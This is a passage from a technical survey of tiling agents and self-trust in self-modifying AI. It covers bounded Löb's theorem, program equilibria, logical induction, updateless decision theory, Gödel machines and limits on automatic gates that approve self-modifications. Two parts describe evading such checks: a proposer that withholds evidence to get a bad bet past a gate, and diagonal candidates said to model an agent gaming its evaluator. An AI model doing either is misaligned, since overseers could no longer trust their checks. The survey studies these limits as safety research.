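4. Steps 1 to 3 form a single proof with *k* as a variable. Substituting a particular number adds only some multiple of log *k* characters, so for large *k* the result is a proof of ψ[*k*] that fits in *g*(*k*) characters.
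5. ψ[*k*] therefore has a short proof, and *p*[*k*] follows.

When *k* is small, the fixed part of the argument exceeds the length limit, so step 4 fails. For *k* above the threshold, Löb's theorem applies much as it does without limits. If T could prove □ₖP → P for all *k* at once, it would prove P, even if P were "0 = 1". A length limit therefore lets an agent justify trust in its own proofs for each fixed *k*, but not through a general argument covering every *k*.

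Duclaux and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for one specific formal system in Lean, a proof-checking language. They proved that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough, so they did not need to assume that *e* is linear. The proof of that bound takes up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of code, most of which AI agents wrote. The proof shows that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it. With this exponent the threshold could be very large, since (log₂ *k*)^16 is greater than *k* until *k* passes 10^32, but the true threshold may be much lower.

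### Two programs that read each other's code

Critch applied the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. The players are programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot with bound *k* searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

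Two copies of FairBot each cooperate only after proving that the other will, so it's not obvious what they will do. Critch and colleagues surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% guessed that the programs would reach the limit of their proof search and defect.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate if *k* is large enough. Let *p*[*k*] be "FairBot with bound *k* cooperates with its copy". If *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *p*[*k*] is true. T can prove this implication, written □ₖ*p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*], for all *k* from FairBot's code. By Critch's theorem, *p*[*k*] is then true for every *k* above some threshold.

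Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead to worse outcomes. Two copies of Critch and colleagues' CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") with large budgets each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. Another of their programs, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, they asked how it plays against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent. A proof that DIMCID will defect also proves its condition, because the "if" part is then false, so it defects. Spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem work the same way, and a length limit doesn't prevent them.

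| Programs | Budget too small for any relevant proof | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| DIMCID and a program that always cooperates | Both cooperate | Only DIMCID defects |
| FairBot and CUPOD | Only FairBot defects | Only FairBot defects |
| FairBot and CupodTrollBot | Only FairBot defects | Unknown |

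When FairBot plays CUPOD, the outcome is the same at every budget. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, swapping the names of the two actions turns each program into the other and turns any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must act differently. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD and defects only if it finds one. It finds none against FairBot, so it cooperates. But to predict this, FairBot must prove that a search with the same budget as its own will fail. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on open questions of this kind.

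More computation can reverse these programs' choice, not just make them better at what they were already doing. An observer who has read a program's code may therefore still need to know its budget, and whether that budget is above or below an uncalculated threshold.

A limit on proof length is also different from a limit on steps. If the scheduler could check one string per step, its million steps would cover only the three-character strings in a 100-character alphabet. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and Critch and colleagues note that two FairBots that tried the right proof first would cooperate within a fraction of a second. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing resources do not cause this behaviour, and suspects that it also occurs outside formal logic.

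### Giving up introspection

Another approach removes one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies the theorem to an agent's beliefs instead of its proofs. In the standard logic of belief, an agent believes every theorem and accepts the consequences of its beliefs. It also has positive introspection, meaning that if it believes P, it believes that it believes P. With self-referential sentences, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem.

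The standard logic also includes the principle that the agent never believes a contradiction, so the agent believes that its own beliefs are consistent. By Löb's theorem, it then believes "0 = 1", just as a formal system that proved its own consistency would prove it.

Ahrenbach avoids this by replacing positive introspection with a weaker rule, that an agent believes P only if, as far as it can tell, it might know P. The agent can then believe that its own beliefs are consistent without also believing "0 = 1". But if it believes P, it can no longer infer that it believes P. For example, the scheduler might believe that a new routine never double-books without believing that it has this belief. It then couldn't use the belief to predict that it will install the routine.

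More seriously, the logic still produces a contradiction about knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the rules that everything the agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore, the agent doesn't know L. This proves L, so L is a theorem and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This form of the knower paradox doesn't use positive introspection.

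One way to avoid the paradox is to forbid the sentences that cause it, but Ahrenbach argues that human-like agents can express them. Another is to drop the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, which Ahrenbach leaves for future work. The rules for belief on their own don't produce the paradox, but an agent that believes every theorem is not bounded in any realistic sense.

### Assertible instead of true

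*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes what an agent needs to establish before it acts. Suppose the scheduler has an assistant that reasons in the same formal system and reports a proof that a schedule is safe. Because of the Löbian obstacle, the scheduler can't infer from the report that the schedule is safe. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

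A simple fix is to let the scheduler take the same actions when it proves "P is provable" as when it proves P. This isn't enough if the scheduler proves only that either P is true or P is provable. It also fails if an action requires a proof that every case is safe, and the scheduler has proved only that each case is provably safe.

Weaver adds the concept of an assertible sentence, meaning one with a perfect rational justification. The main rules are:

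- If A holds, then A is assertible.
- If A and "A implies B" are assertible, then B is assertible.
- If every instance of a general statement is assertible, then so is the general statement.

The system has an additional axiom that its other axioms are assertible. The system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, because each proof starts from assertible axioms and every step preserves assertibility. Under Weaver's "box rule", if A licenses an action, so does "A is assertible". This lets the scheduler act on the assistant's report and solves the two cases where the simple fix failed.

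In exchange, the agent can't infer A from "A is assertible". If it could, a sentence that denied its own assertibility would lead to a contradiction. For sentences about assertibility, the agent must also give up the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false.

The strongest objection is that the agent's trust in itself means very little. The rules would still hold if every sentence were assertible, including "0 = 1", so a consistent system of this kind can never prove that a sentence is not assertible. Weaver gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, which is consistent even though the added axiom is false. Its extension proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but also that "0 = 1" is. Weaver proves in reply that if the original axioms are true, the extended system never proves a false arithmetical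 sentence or proves that one is assertible. The designer has to establish that the axioms are true, because the agent can't.

The box rule also doesn't help with a successor that acts for itself, since the parent must approve all the successor's decisions in advance. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act. In a self-modifying agent, this would mean restricting which parts of its code it can rewrite. The scheduler could replace its theorem prover, for example, but not the code that starts jobs, so every action would still have to go through the old code and meet the original standard. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's objection to separating internal from external actions also applies here, because running a new theorem prover has physical effects.

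If the successor must act, Weaver uses an endless series of unspecified numbers, each smaller than the last, and gives one to each agent in turn. An agent must prove that its action makes the goal assertible that many times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". A later agent seems to face a stricter test, so its parent can trust it. But ordinary whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever, and Weaver doubts that the problem has a standard solution in its current form.

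### Arithmetic that proves its own consistency

Gödel's second theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic, so a weaker system might be able to prove its own consistency. The computer scientist Dan Willard began publishing such "self-verifying" systems in 1993 and collected many of the results in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011).

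Willard's systems can check that 12 × 15 = 180, but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. This matters because multiplication produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give a number with more than 300 digits. Gödel's argument represents proofs as numbers and turns them into longer proofs, so the system must be able to show that the larger numbers exist.

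Some of these systems can prove that every two numbers have a sum, but they can verify their own consistency only for restricted kinds of proof, which can't use intermediate lemmas in the usual way. This severely restricts a bounded agent because, as Pudlák notes, removing lemmas can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard also had to give up the guarantee that every two numbers have a sum. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) uses a different construction.

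One objection is that Willard's systems simply include their own consistency as an axiom, but Willard proved that adding this axiom doesn't make them inconsistent, whereas it would make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. The more serious objection is that a consistent system can still prove false statements, and Willard's systems can prove only an approximation of their soundness schema. A parent using one could prove that its successor will never prove "0 = 1", but it still couldn't conclude that an action is safe from the fact that its successor has proved it safe.

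## Self-trust with probabilities

An agent that reasons in probabilities only has to expect its successor to do at least as well as the alternatives, not prove that the successor is safe. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning, so the agent might be able to trust a successor like itself.

The proof of the theorem fails if "T proves P" becomes "the agent gives P a probability of at least 90%". The proof several times infers Q from P and "if P, then Q". An agent that is 90% sure of P and 90% sure of "if P, then Q" may be only 80% sure of Q, which is below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 100% prevents this loss, but the proof then requires an agent that is certain of P to also be certain that it is certain of P. The best-known theory of how an agent can know its own probabilities does not provide this second certainty.

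Probabilities also create a problem that proofs don't have, because new evidence can overturn a probable conclusion. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's coin example, a proposer that has seen the coin can get a bad bet past the gate by withholding what it saw. If it suggests the bet only after tails, every bet that reaches the gate pays $10 instead of the average of $30. The gate should treat the proposal itself as evidence and calculate the bet's expected value given that this proposer suggested it. But that requires an accurate model of the proposer, and one attraction of a proof-checking gate was that it didn't need such a model.

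A successor will also be better informed than its parent, because it will have seen more evidence and worked out more. The parent can't check that evidence in advance, so it needs a reason to accept the successor's probabilities as they stand. It also needs to know something about its own probabilities.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

No coherent agent can know all its own probabilities exactly. Let G be the sentence "the agent gives G a probability below 1/2". If the agent knows that its probability for G is below 1/2, it is certain that G is true, so the probability must be 1, which is a contradiction. If it knows that the probability is 1/2 or more, it is certain that G is false, so the probability must be 0, which is also a contradiction.

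In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoid the contradiction by allowing an arbitrarily small error. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

*a* < P(φ) < *b* ⟹ P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1

If the probability of φ lies strictly between two limits, the agent is certain that it does. So the agent can know the probability to as many decimal places as it likes, but may not know whether the probability is exactly on a boundary. G now has a probability of exactly 1/2. The agent is certain that the value is between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer limits, but gives even odds that it is just below 1/2. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction similarly, by answering at random at the threshold.

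MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem, which implies that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth.

Because of this small error, the agent is certain of a false statement about itself. Let H be the sentence "the agent gives H a probability below 1". If H's probability were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of H, which contradicts H's probability being below 1. H therefore has probability 1, yet the agent is certain that H's probability is below 1. It is also certain that the gap between H's probability and 1 is smaller than 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on without end. A gap that small would have to be 1 divided by a number larger than every ordinary whole number.

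*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that every coherent assignment of probabilities that satisfies the principle gives all its probability to nonstandard models, where such oversized numbers exist. This happens because the probabilities must be countably additive, meaning that they add up correctly over infinitely many cases. A weaker kind of probability, which adds up correctly only over finitely many cases, can be limited to the ordinary numbers and still meet many of the same requirements.

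This logic is also subject to the procrastination paradox, even though the mistake it allows is infinitesimal. More practically, the proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. *How to express self-referential probability* instead uses a separate predicate for truth. If it is *true* that φ has at least a given probability, the agent is certain that it does. In a theory of truth like Saul Kripke's, paradoxical sentences such as G are neither true nor false, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

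### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to claims that an agent could settle by thinking longer, such as whether a search routine will ever double-book a machine.

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. As Demski explains, this argument assumes that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has worked out more mathematics can always take money from a bounded agent. Logical induction therefore requires only that nobody can exploit the agent indefinitely with an easily computed strategy.

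The method simulates a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the agent's probability for it. A separate program searches for proofs and outputs more theorems each day. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, and the market is a logical inductor if none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose a routine never double-books, but the proof for each morning's job list takes weeks to arrive. If "no double booking on today's list" sells for 60 cents, a trader that buys it every morning eventually earns 40 cents a share. The trader could do this forever, so the price has to rise towards $1, which means the agent learns the pattern without waiting for each proof.

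To set the prices, the algorithm admits the traders one by one and gives each a limited budget. Each day it looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders would gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a fixed-point theorem applies too.

Some sentences in the market are about the market's own prices, and traders can bet on those as well. This gives a logical inductor several kinds of self-knowledge:

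- If it gives a claim a probability between two limits, with some room to spare, it learns to be nearly certain that it does.
- Its current probability approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. If a price is equally likely to be 20 or 80 cents next week, it should be about 50 cents today, or a trader could profit from the difference.
- If it supposes that its future self will give a claim probability *p*, its own probability on that supposition also approaches *p*. A comment under *Working through a small tiling result* describes this as the best approach its author knows for grounding trust in a computable set of probabilities.

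The last property is close to what a parent agent needs. It lets an agent defer to its later beliefs without knowing what evidence or reasoning will produce them, as the Vingean principle requires.

However, the guarantees hold only in the limit. A logical inductor may make any finite number of mistakes first, and its early beliefs can be almost anything. If the scheduler has to decide about a rewrite on day 100, it has no way to tell whether its beliefs are reliable yet. The computation is also far too large, because the algorithm has to check its prices against every combination of truth values for the sentences that traders are betting on. Thirty sentences have over a billion combinations, about a thousand times the scheduler's budget.

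Trusting one's later beliefs also isn't the same as trusting one's later actions. Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. Such an agent eventually expects no gain from handing its next few actions over to an easily computed alternative. The result covers only sequences of actions that the agent can write out in advance, which excludes alternatives that react to the environment or to the agent's own prices.

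The number of steps is also fixed. The proof establishes trust for one step, uses that to establish trust for two, and so on. Each stage is only approximately right, and if the chain grew longer every day, the new errors might never vanish. Wyeth's swimmer has a similar problem, because a plan is worth starting only if the agent trusts itself at every later stroke. The approach can also fail if the agent forgets information, because its later self is then no longer a reliable guide for an earlier self that still has it.

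### Agents that decide as if in advance

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport start from the agent's decision rule instead of its beliefs. Under most decision rules, an agent updates on what it has observed and then chooses the best action. This can give the agent a reason to replace the rule.

In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. After heads, an agent that updates on the result sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

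An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, has no need to bind itself beforehand. It takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in, so it pays the $10.

In Demski's formalism, a policy π assigns an action to every observation, which includes the agent's memories. Some actions are self-modifying: they force particular responses to particular observations. Each of these has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot pretending to do so. A self-modifying policy's effective behaviour is the ordinary policy you get by replacing its self-modifying actions with their counterparts and writing the forced responses directly into the policy.

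The later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax_π E(*u* | π\* = π)

Here *u* is utility, E is the expected value under the agent's original beliefs, and argmax picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Demski assumes that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on effective behaviour. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. The theorem is that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof is that any such policy has an ordinary counterpart with the same effective behaviour and therefore the same value. The agent may still modify itself when it is indifferent.

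This agent decides its response to every possible observation in a single calculation, so it hardly needs to trust itself. Demski says that trusting a process is trivial when you already know its output. A powerful agent could not plan this way, because it will need to do new thinking when new situations arise.

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time:

π\*(*o*) = argmax_a E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)

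This leaves later choices open, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it assigns probability *q* to pressing red the other time, pressing red has an expected value of 5*q* dollars and pressing green 10(1 − *q*) dollars. If *q* is above two thirds, it therefore presses red both times and gets $5. Such an agent would accept a modification that forced it to press green.

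A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude problems like this. Demski first excludes them by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own. The theorem then follows almost immediately, but Demski considers the assumption bold and unjustifiable because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

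### The theorem for one changed response

Theorem 3, the main result, replaces that assumption with five others.

| Assumption | In words |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation. The response it forces can't itself be a self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to, if one was going to give the forced response anyway. |
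| Faith in Joint Argmax | Suppose the agent knows only that its second response will come from the best pair of responses. It expects to do at least as well as if it knew which response that was. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, though it may not know which actions the rule will produce. |

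Suppose that on a quiet morning the scheduler could rewrite its response to one particular busy morning, so that it would have to use a fast routine. It can reason as follows:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then using the fast routine anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of responses to the two mornings, with no self-modification on the quiet one.
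3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best quiet-morning action combined with "on the busy morning, I will do whatever belongs to the best pair".
4. By Action Coordination, whatever belongs to the best pair is also whatever looks best on the busy morning alone.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the scheduler will do that anyway. The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action on the quiet morning.

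The scheduler trusts the choice it will make on the busy morning because of how it will make that choice, without ever predicting it. The result is therefore Vingean in a way that the theorem for UDT 1.1 is not.

Limited Self-Modification makes the argument work by reducing every rewrite to a comparison between two responses, but it also excludes almost every change that a self-improving agent would want to make. A new search routine, for example, changes the scheduler's response to every job list. The theorem covers only a change to its response to one list after one particular history, because memories count as part of the observation. The assumption also rules out modifications that force further modifications, so there can be no chain of successors, even though trust along such a chain was the original reason for studying tiling. The formalism also assumes that modifications always work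 as intended and can't inspect the current policy to decide what to change.

Demski calls these restrictions severe and expects that later theorems can relax them considerably, but not completely if the agent has to learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. The same applies to an endless chain of small changes. This argument seems right, but it doesn't rule out changes that affect many responses and then expire. The scheduler could try a new routine for thirty days and learn how well it worked over that period. The argument also applies only to learning from experience, and a proof about the new code could still cover every future case.

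A commenter under *Seeking Collaborators* would accept a much stronger restriction and suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while letting the rest of the system become very powerful. This might make its good properties easier to establish.

One of the two weaknesses Demski admits in the proof is that the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations, which can lead to the paradoxes that Christiano and colleagues dealt with. Basing the proof on their reflection principle would improve it, but the agent would then need probabilities that nobody can feasibly compute.

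The other weakness is the assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Demski compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose the scheduler values one busy-morning response at 6 and another at 5, but thinks it is equally likely to pick either because it may miscalculate. It then expects 5.5 from leaving the choice open and 6 from forcing the better response now, so it prefers to modify itself. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 6 from leaving the choice open. A bounded agent has good reason to doubt its later calculations, so the theorem does not cover the case where self-trust is hardest.

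### Adding computational limits

Demski hopes to fix both weaknesses by combining UDT with logical induction. The two are hard to combine because an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs are close to arbitrary.

A variant of counterfactual mugging shows what a better theory should do. Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Suppose that after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. The agent should use them to estimate the bias, and agree to pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay, because the coin is fair on average. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right, in effect using new evidence unless it has a reason not to.

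Demski wants an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, so that a poor starting point does little harm once it has thought for longer. It isn't clear how to formalize this, since thinking doesn't produce a neat list of observations. One option is to count the agent's complete set of beliefs as the observation, but a sentence listing them all is much longer than any the market has priced so far.

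Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for the probabilities of such long sentences. The rules make each day's change in beliefs look like an ordinary update on evidence, but they are still too loose. They allow an agent to be certain that its prices will never change, and it then gives probability zero to every change that happens. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski to define UDT for logical inductors didn't produce a tiling theorem.

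### Results since March 2025

*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by allowing an error. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε. In the example above, ε is 0.5. The other steps of the proof do not increase the error.

The paper then considers the inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test hypotheses that promise more than the agent expects. It shows that as such an agent learns, its average error over all rounds approaches zero. One version of the result needs strong assumptions about how the agent's responses in different situations affect each other. Another instead has the agent commit to trying every combination of responses again and again, though less and less often. The agent can learn the value of an irreversible modification without carrying it out. By Fine-Grained Fairness, it can pretend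 to make the change and then give the response that the change would force.

An average that approaches zero is a weak safeguard against permanent changes. The agent may still strictly prefer to modify itself in some rounds, as long as those rounds become rare or the preference becomes slight, and a single early mistake could remove the decision rule that the theorem is about. The exploring version also applies only if the agent faces the same choices many times. Both versions still assume Limited Self-Modification, and weakening that assumption is the first open question the paper lists. If the successor has its own market of beliefs instead of sharing its parent's, part of the proof has to be rewritten.

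Demski has continued with a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, and traces it to Garrabrant's suggestion that UDT agents could coordinate by communicating (abramdemski, 2025). The first proof sketch was wrong, and Demski discarded several drafts while using the language model Claude 4 to work out the details. In a late-2024 funding proposal, Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling except a few students, and named slow progress as the biggest problem with the research. Demski thought AI might soon speed up the work, but perhaps too late to be useful.

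### Estimates that further arguments can change

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes another approach to uncertainty about mathematics, a heuristic estimator that resembles a proof checker but accepts arguments that fall short of proof. The estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess that further arguments may change. It treats two things as independent unless given a reason to think they are related.

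A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs up to *N* in which both are prime, and infinitely many in total. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs in which *x* and *x* + 1 are both prime, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. A good estimator would be almost certain that there are infinitely many of these pairs until someone pointed this out, and would then drop the claim. Its probabilities don't account for the chance that such an argument exists.

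One conjecture is that a heuristic estimator could trust itself, meaning that it would adopt its own later estimate if it learned what that estimate was. This would give an agent a reason to rely on a successor's conclusions without repeating the work. The conjecture is hard to test without an estimator, and Christiano and colleagues knew of none with all six of the basic properties they think one should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. They also don't expect every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, so even a good estimator's later estimate could sometimes be worse than its earlier one.

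## What an automatic check on a self-modification can guarantee

An estimate that further arguments may overturn is a weak reason to approve a permanent change, so an automatic check can require a proof instead. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent designed around such a check.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as the scheduler's search routine. The other looks for proofs about the machine itself, using axioms that its designer supplies. The axioms describe:

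- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's complete initial code
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which can include probabilities
- the utility function, which takes computing time into account
- the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability

The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something read from the machine's own memory, so they can't write an invalid step. They also write candidate rewrites. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved a "target theorem" of this form:

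*u*(switch to the rewrite at time *t*) > *u*(keep the current code at time *t*)

Here *u* is expected utility, and *t* is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The rewrite can replace any software in the machine, including the proof searcher, except for a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock. It can replace the utility function only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one.

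The search is thorough but slow. In each phase, the machine doubles the total time available and divides it among the proof-writing programs, giving longer programs smaller shares. Suppose a program with a share of one thousandth needs 5,000 steps to write the required proof. It first gets enough time in the 23rd phase, when the search may have used about 17 million steps. A program of fifty instructions in a ten-instruction language would have a share of 1/10^50, so no real machine would get to it. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can speed up its own proof searcher if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile.

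### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now has higher expected utility than waiting for the search to produce something else. This follows because the value of continuing to search already includes every better rewrite that the search would find later.

Suppose the scheduler finds a routine on Monday that saves ten minutes each morning, and would find one on Wednesday that saves thirty. If Monday's rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, the scheduler can make both changes and has no reason to wait. If it deletes the proof searcher, waiting is better, so a system with true axioms can't prove the target theorem.

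One proof therefore covers a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine avoids a regress of metareasoning and doesn't need separate levels of reasoning about its reasoning. But it has to prove something about its entire future before it changes any of its code.

Schmidhuber's theorem is weaker than it sounds. It compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own search would find from its own axioms, and a machine that never finds a proof satisfies the theorem because it never changes. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the theorem needs the stronger assumption that whatever they imply about utility is true.

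### Approving a better proof searcher

Schmidhuber expects some improvements to be easy to prove because the machine only has to show which expected utility is higher, without calculating both. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher would surely be worth the negligible time the change takes.

But a faster proof searcher finds proofs that the old one would never have reached, and the machine will act on them. To approve the faster searcher, the machine would have to trust those proofs in advance, so it runs into the Löbian obstacle.

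The machine can approve a more modest change, in which the new searcher goes through the same proofs as the old one and gives the time it saves to the scheduling routine. The machine then only needs to prove that the routine does better with more time. This change loses most of the benefit, because the main reason to speed up the search is to find rewrites that the old search would have missed.

Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the machine can't prove any rewrite strictly better than continuing, since continuing might, by luck, lead to the best possible policy. This seems slightly too strong. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver is in a long setup phase when the machine could be earning the maximum reward by pressing a lever. Continuing can't be better than pressing the lever immediately, even if the machine finds the luckiest proof, so it can prove that it should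 press the lever. But this works only when the rewrite is already the best possible policy. Schmidhuber also suggests requiring only that a rewrite be no worse than continuing, but most rewrites would still fail, because the machine can't prove that they would do as well as a policy that might be the best possible.

### Sound gates and complete gates

Most gates don't check proofs. Moser and colleagues asked what any fully automatic gate can guarantee. Their gate *V* takes the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, and always stops with an answer, 1 to accept or 0 to reject. For a score *J* that measures how good a program really is:

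- *V* is sound if it accepts only improvements: whenever *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1, *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*).
- *V* is complete if it accepts every improvement: whenever *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1.

Either guarantee is trivial on its own, since a gate can simply reject everything or accept everything.

Moser and colleagues' Theorem 1 is that no gate is both, even for a very simple score. Let *J*(*p*) be 1 if *p* eventually stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0. Otherwise *J*(*p*) is 0. The proof uses the diagonal construction:

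1. Let *p* be a program that immediately outputs 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0.
2. Take any gate *V*. Write a program *q* that computes *V*(*p*, *q*), then outputs 0 if *V* accepts and 1 if *V* rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem lets *q* use its own code in this way. Since *V* always stops, so does *q*.
3. If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no improvement, so *V* isn't sound.
4. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so *V* isn't complete.

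The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one possible behaviour above another. A robot's expected reward over a week would qualify.

As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It adds the explicit candidate *q*, which they describe as the formal counterpart of an agent gaming its evaluator. The comparison is loose because an agent that games a test suite usually produces something bad that passes the tests, whereas *q* must also be good if the gate rejects it. A cautious gate can also reject *q* and lose only one peculiar improvement. The theorem guarantees at least one failure for each gate, but it doesn't show how often failures occur among the candidates that a real proposer would write.

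By Theorem 2, no gate that reads the proposer's code can be guaranteed to return an improvement whenever the proposer would suggest one, even if it doesn't have to judge every candidate. Suppose a proposer suggests *q* and then endless copies of the current program *p*. The candidate *q* runs the gate on this proposer, and outputs 0 if the gate picks *q* and 1 if it doesn't. If the gate picks *q*, it has picked a failure. If it doesn't, *q* is an improvement, and the gate has returned either nothing or a copy of *p*.

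### Random, hidden and stateful gates

Real gates are often less predictable than *V*, but Moser and colleagues showed that this doesn't restore the guarantee.

A gate that flips coins cannot keep its chance of a wrong answer to a third or less on every candidate. If it could, a program could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips and accept the candidate if the gate accepts in at least half of them. This program would be slow but would always finish, so it would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

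Designers could also hide the gate's code from the proposer. The diagonal candidate still exists, but a proposer that doesn't know the code is much less likely to write it. Hiding the code is a reasonable defence against a particular proposer, though it weakens over time because every acceptance or rejection reveals something about the gate.

A gate that stores earlier candidates behaves like an ordinary gate in each state of its memory. So for every state there is a candidate that defeats it, though the candidate may differ between states.

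Adding a second AI system as a reviewer doesn't help either, because the gate and the reviewer together are still a program. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person isn't a program that always stops with an answer, but people may still judge self-modifications badly.

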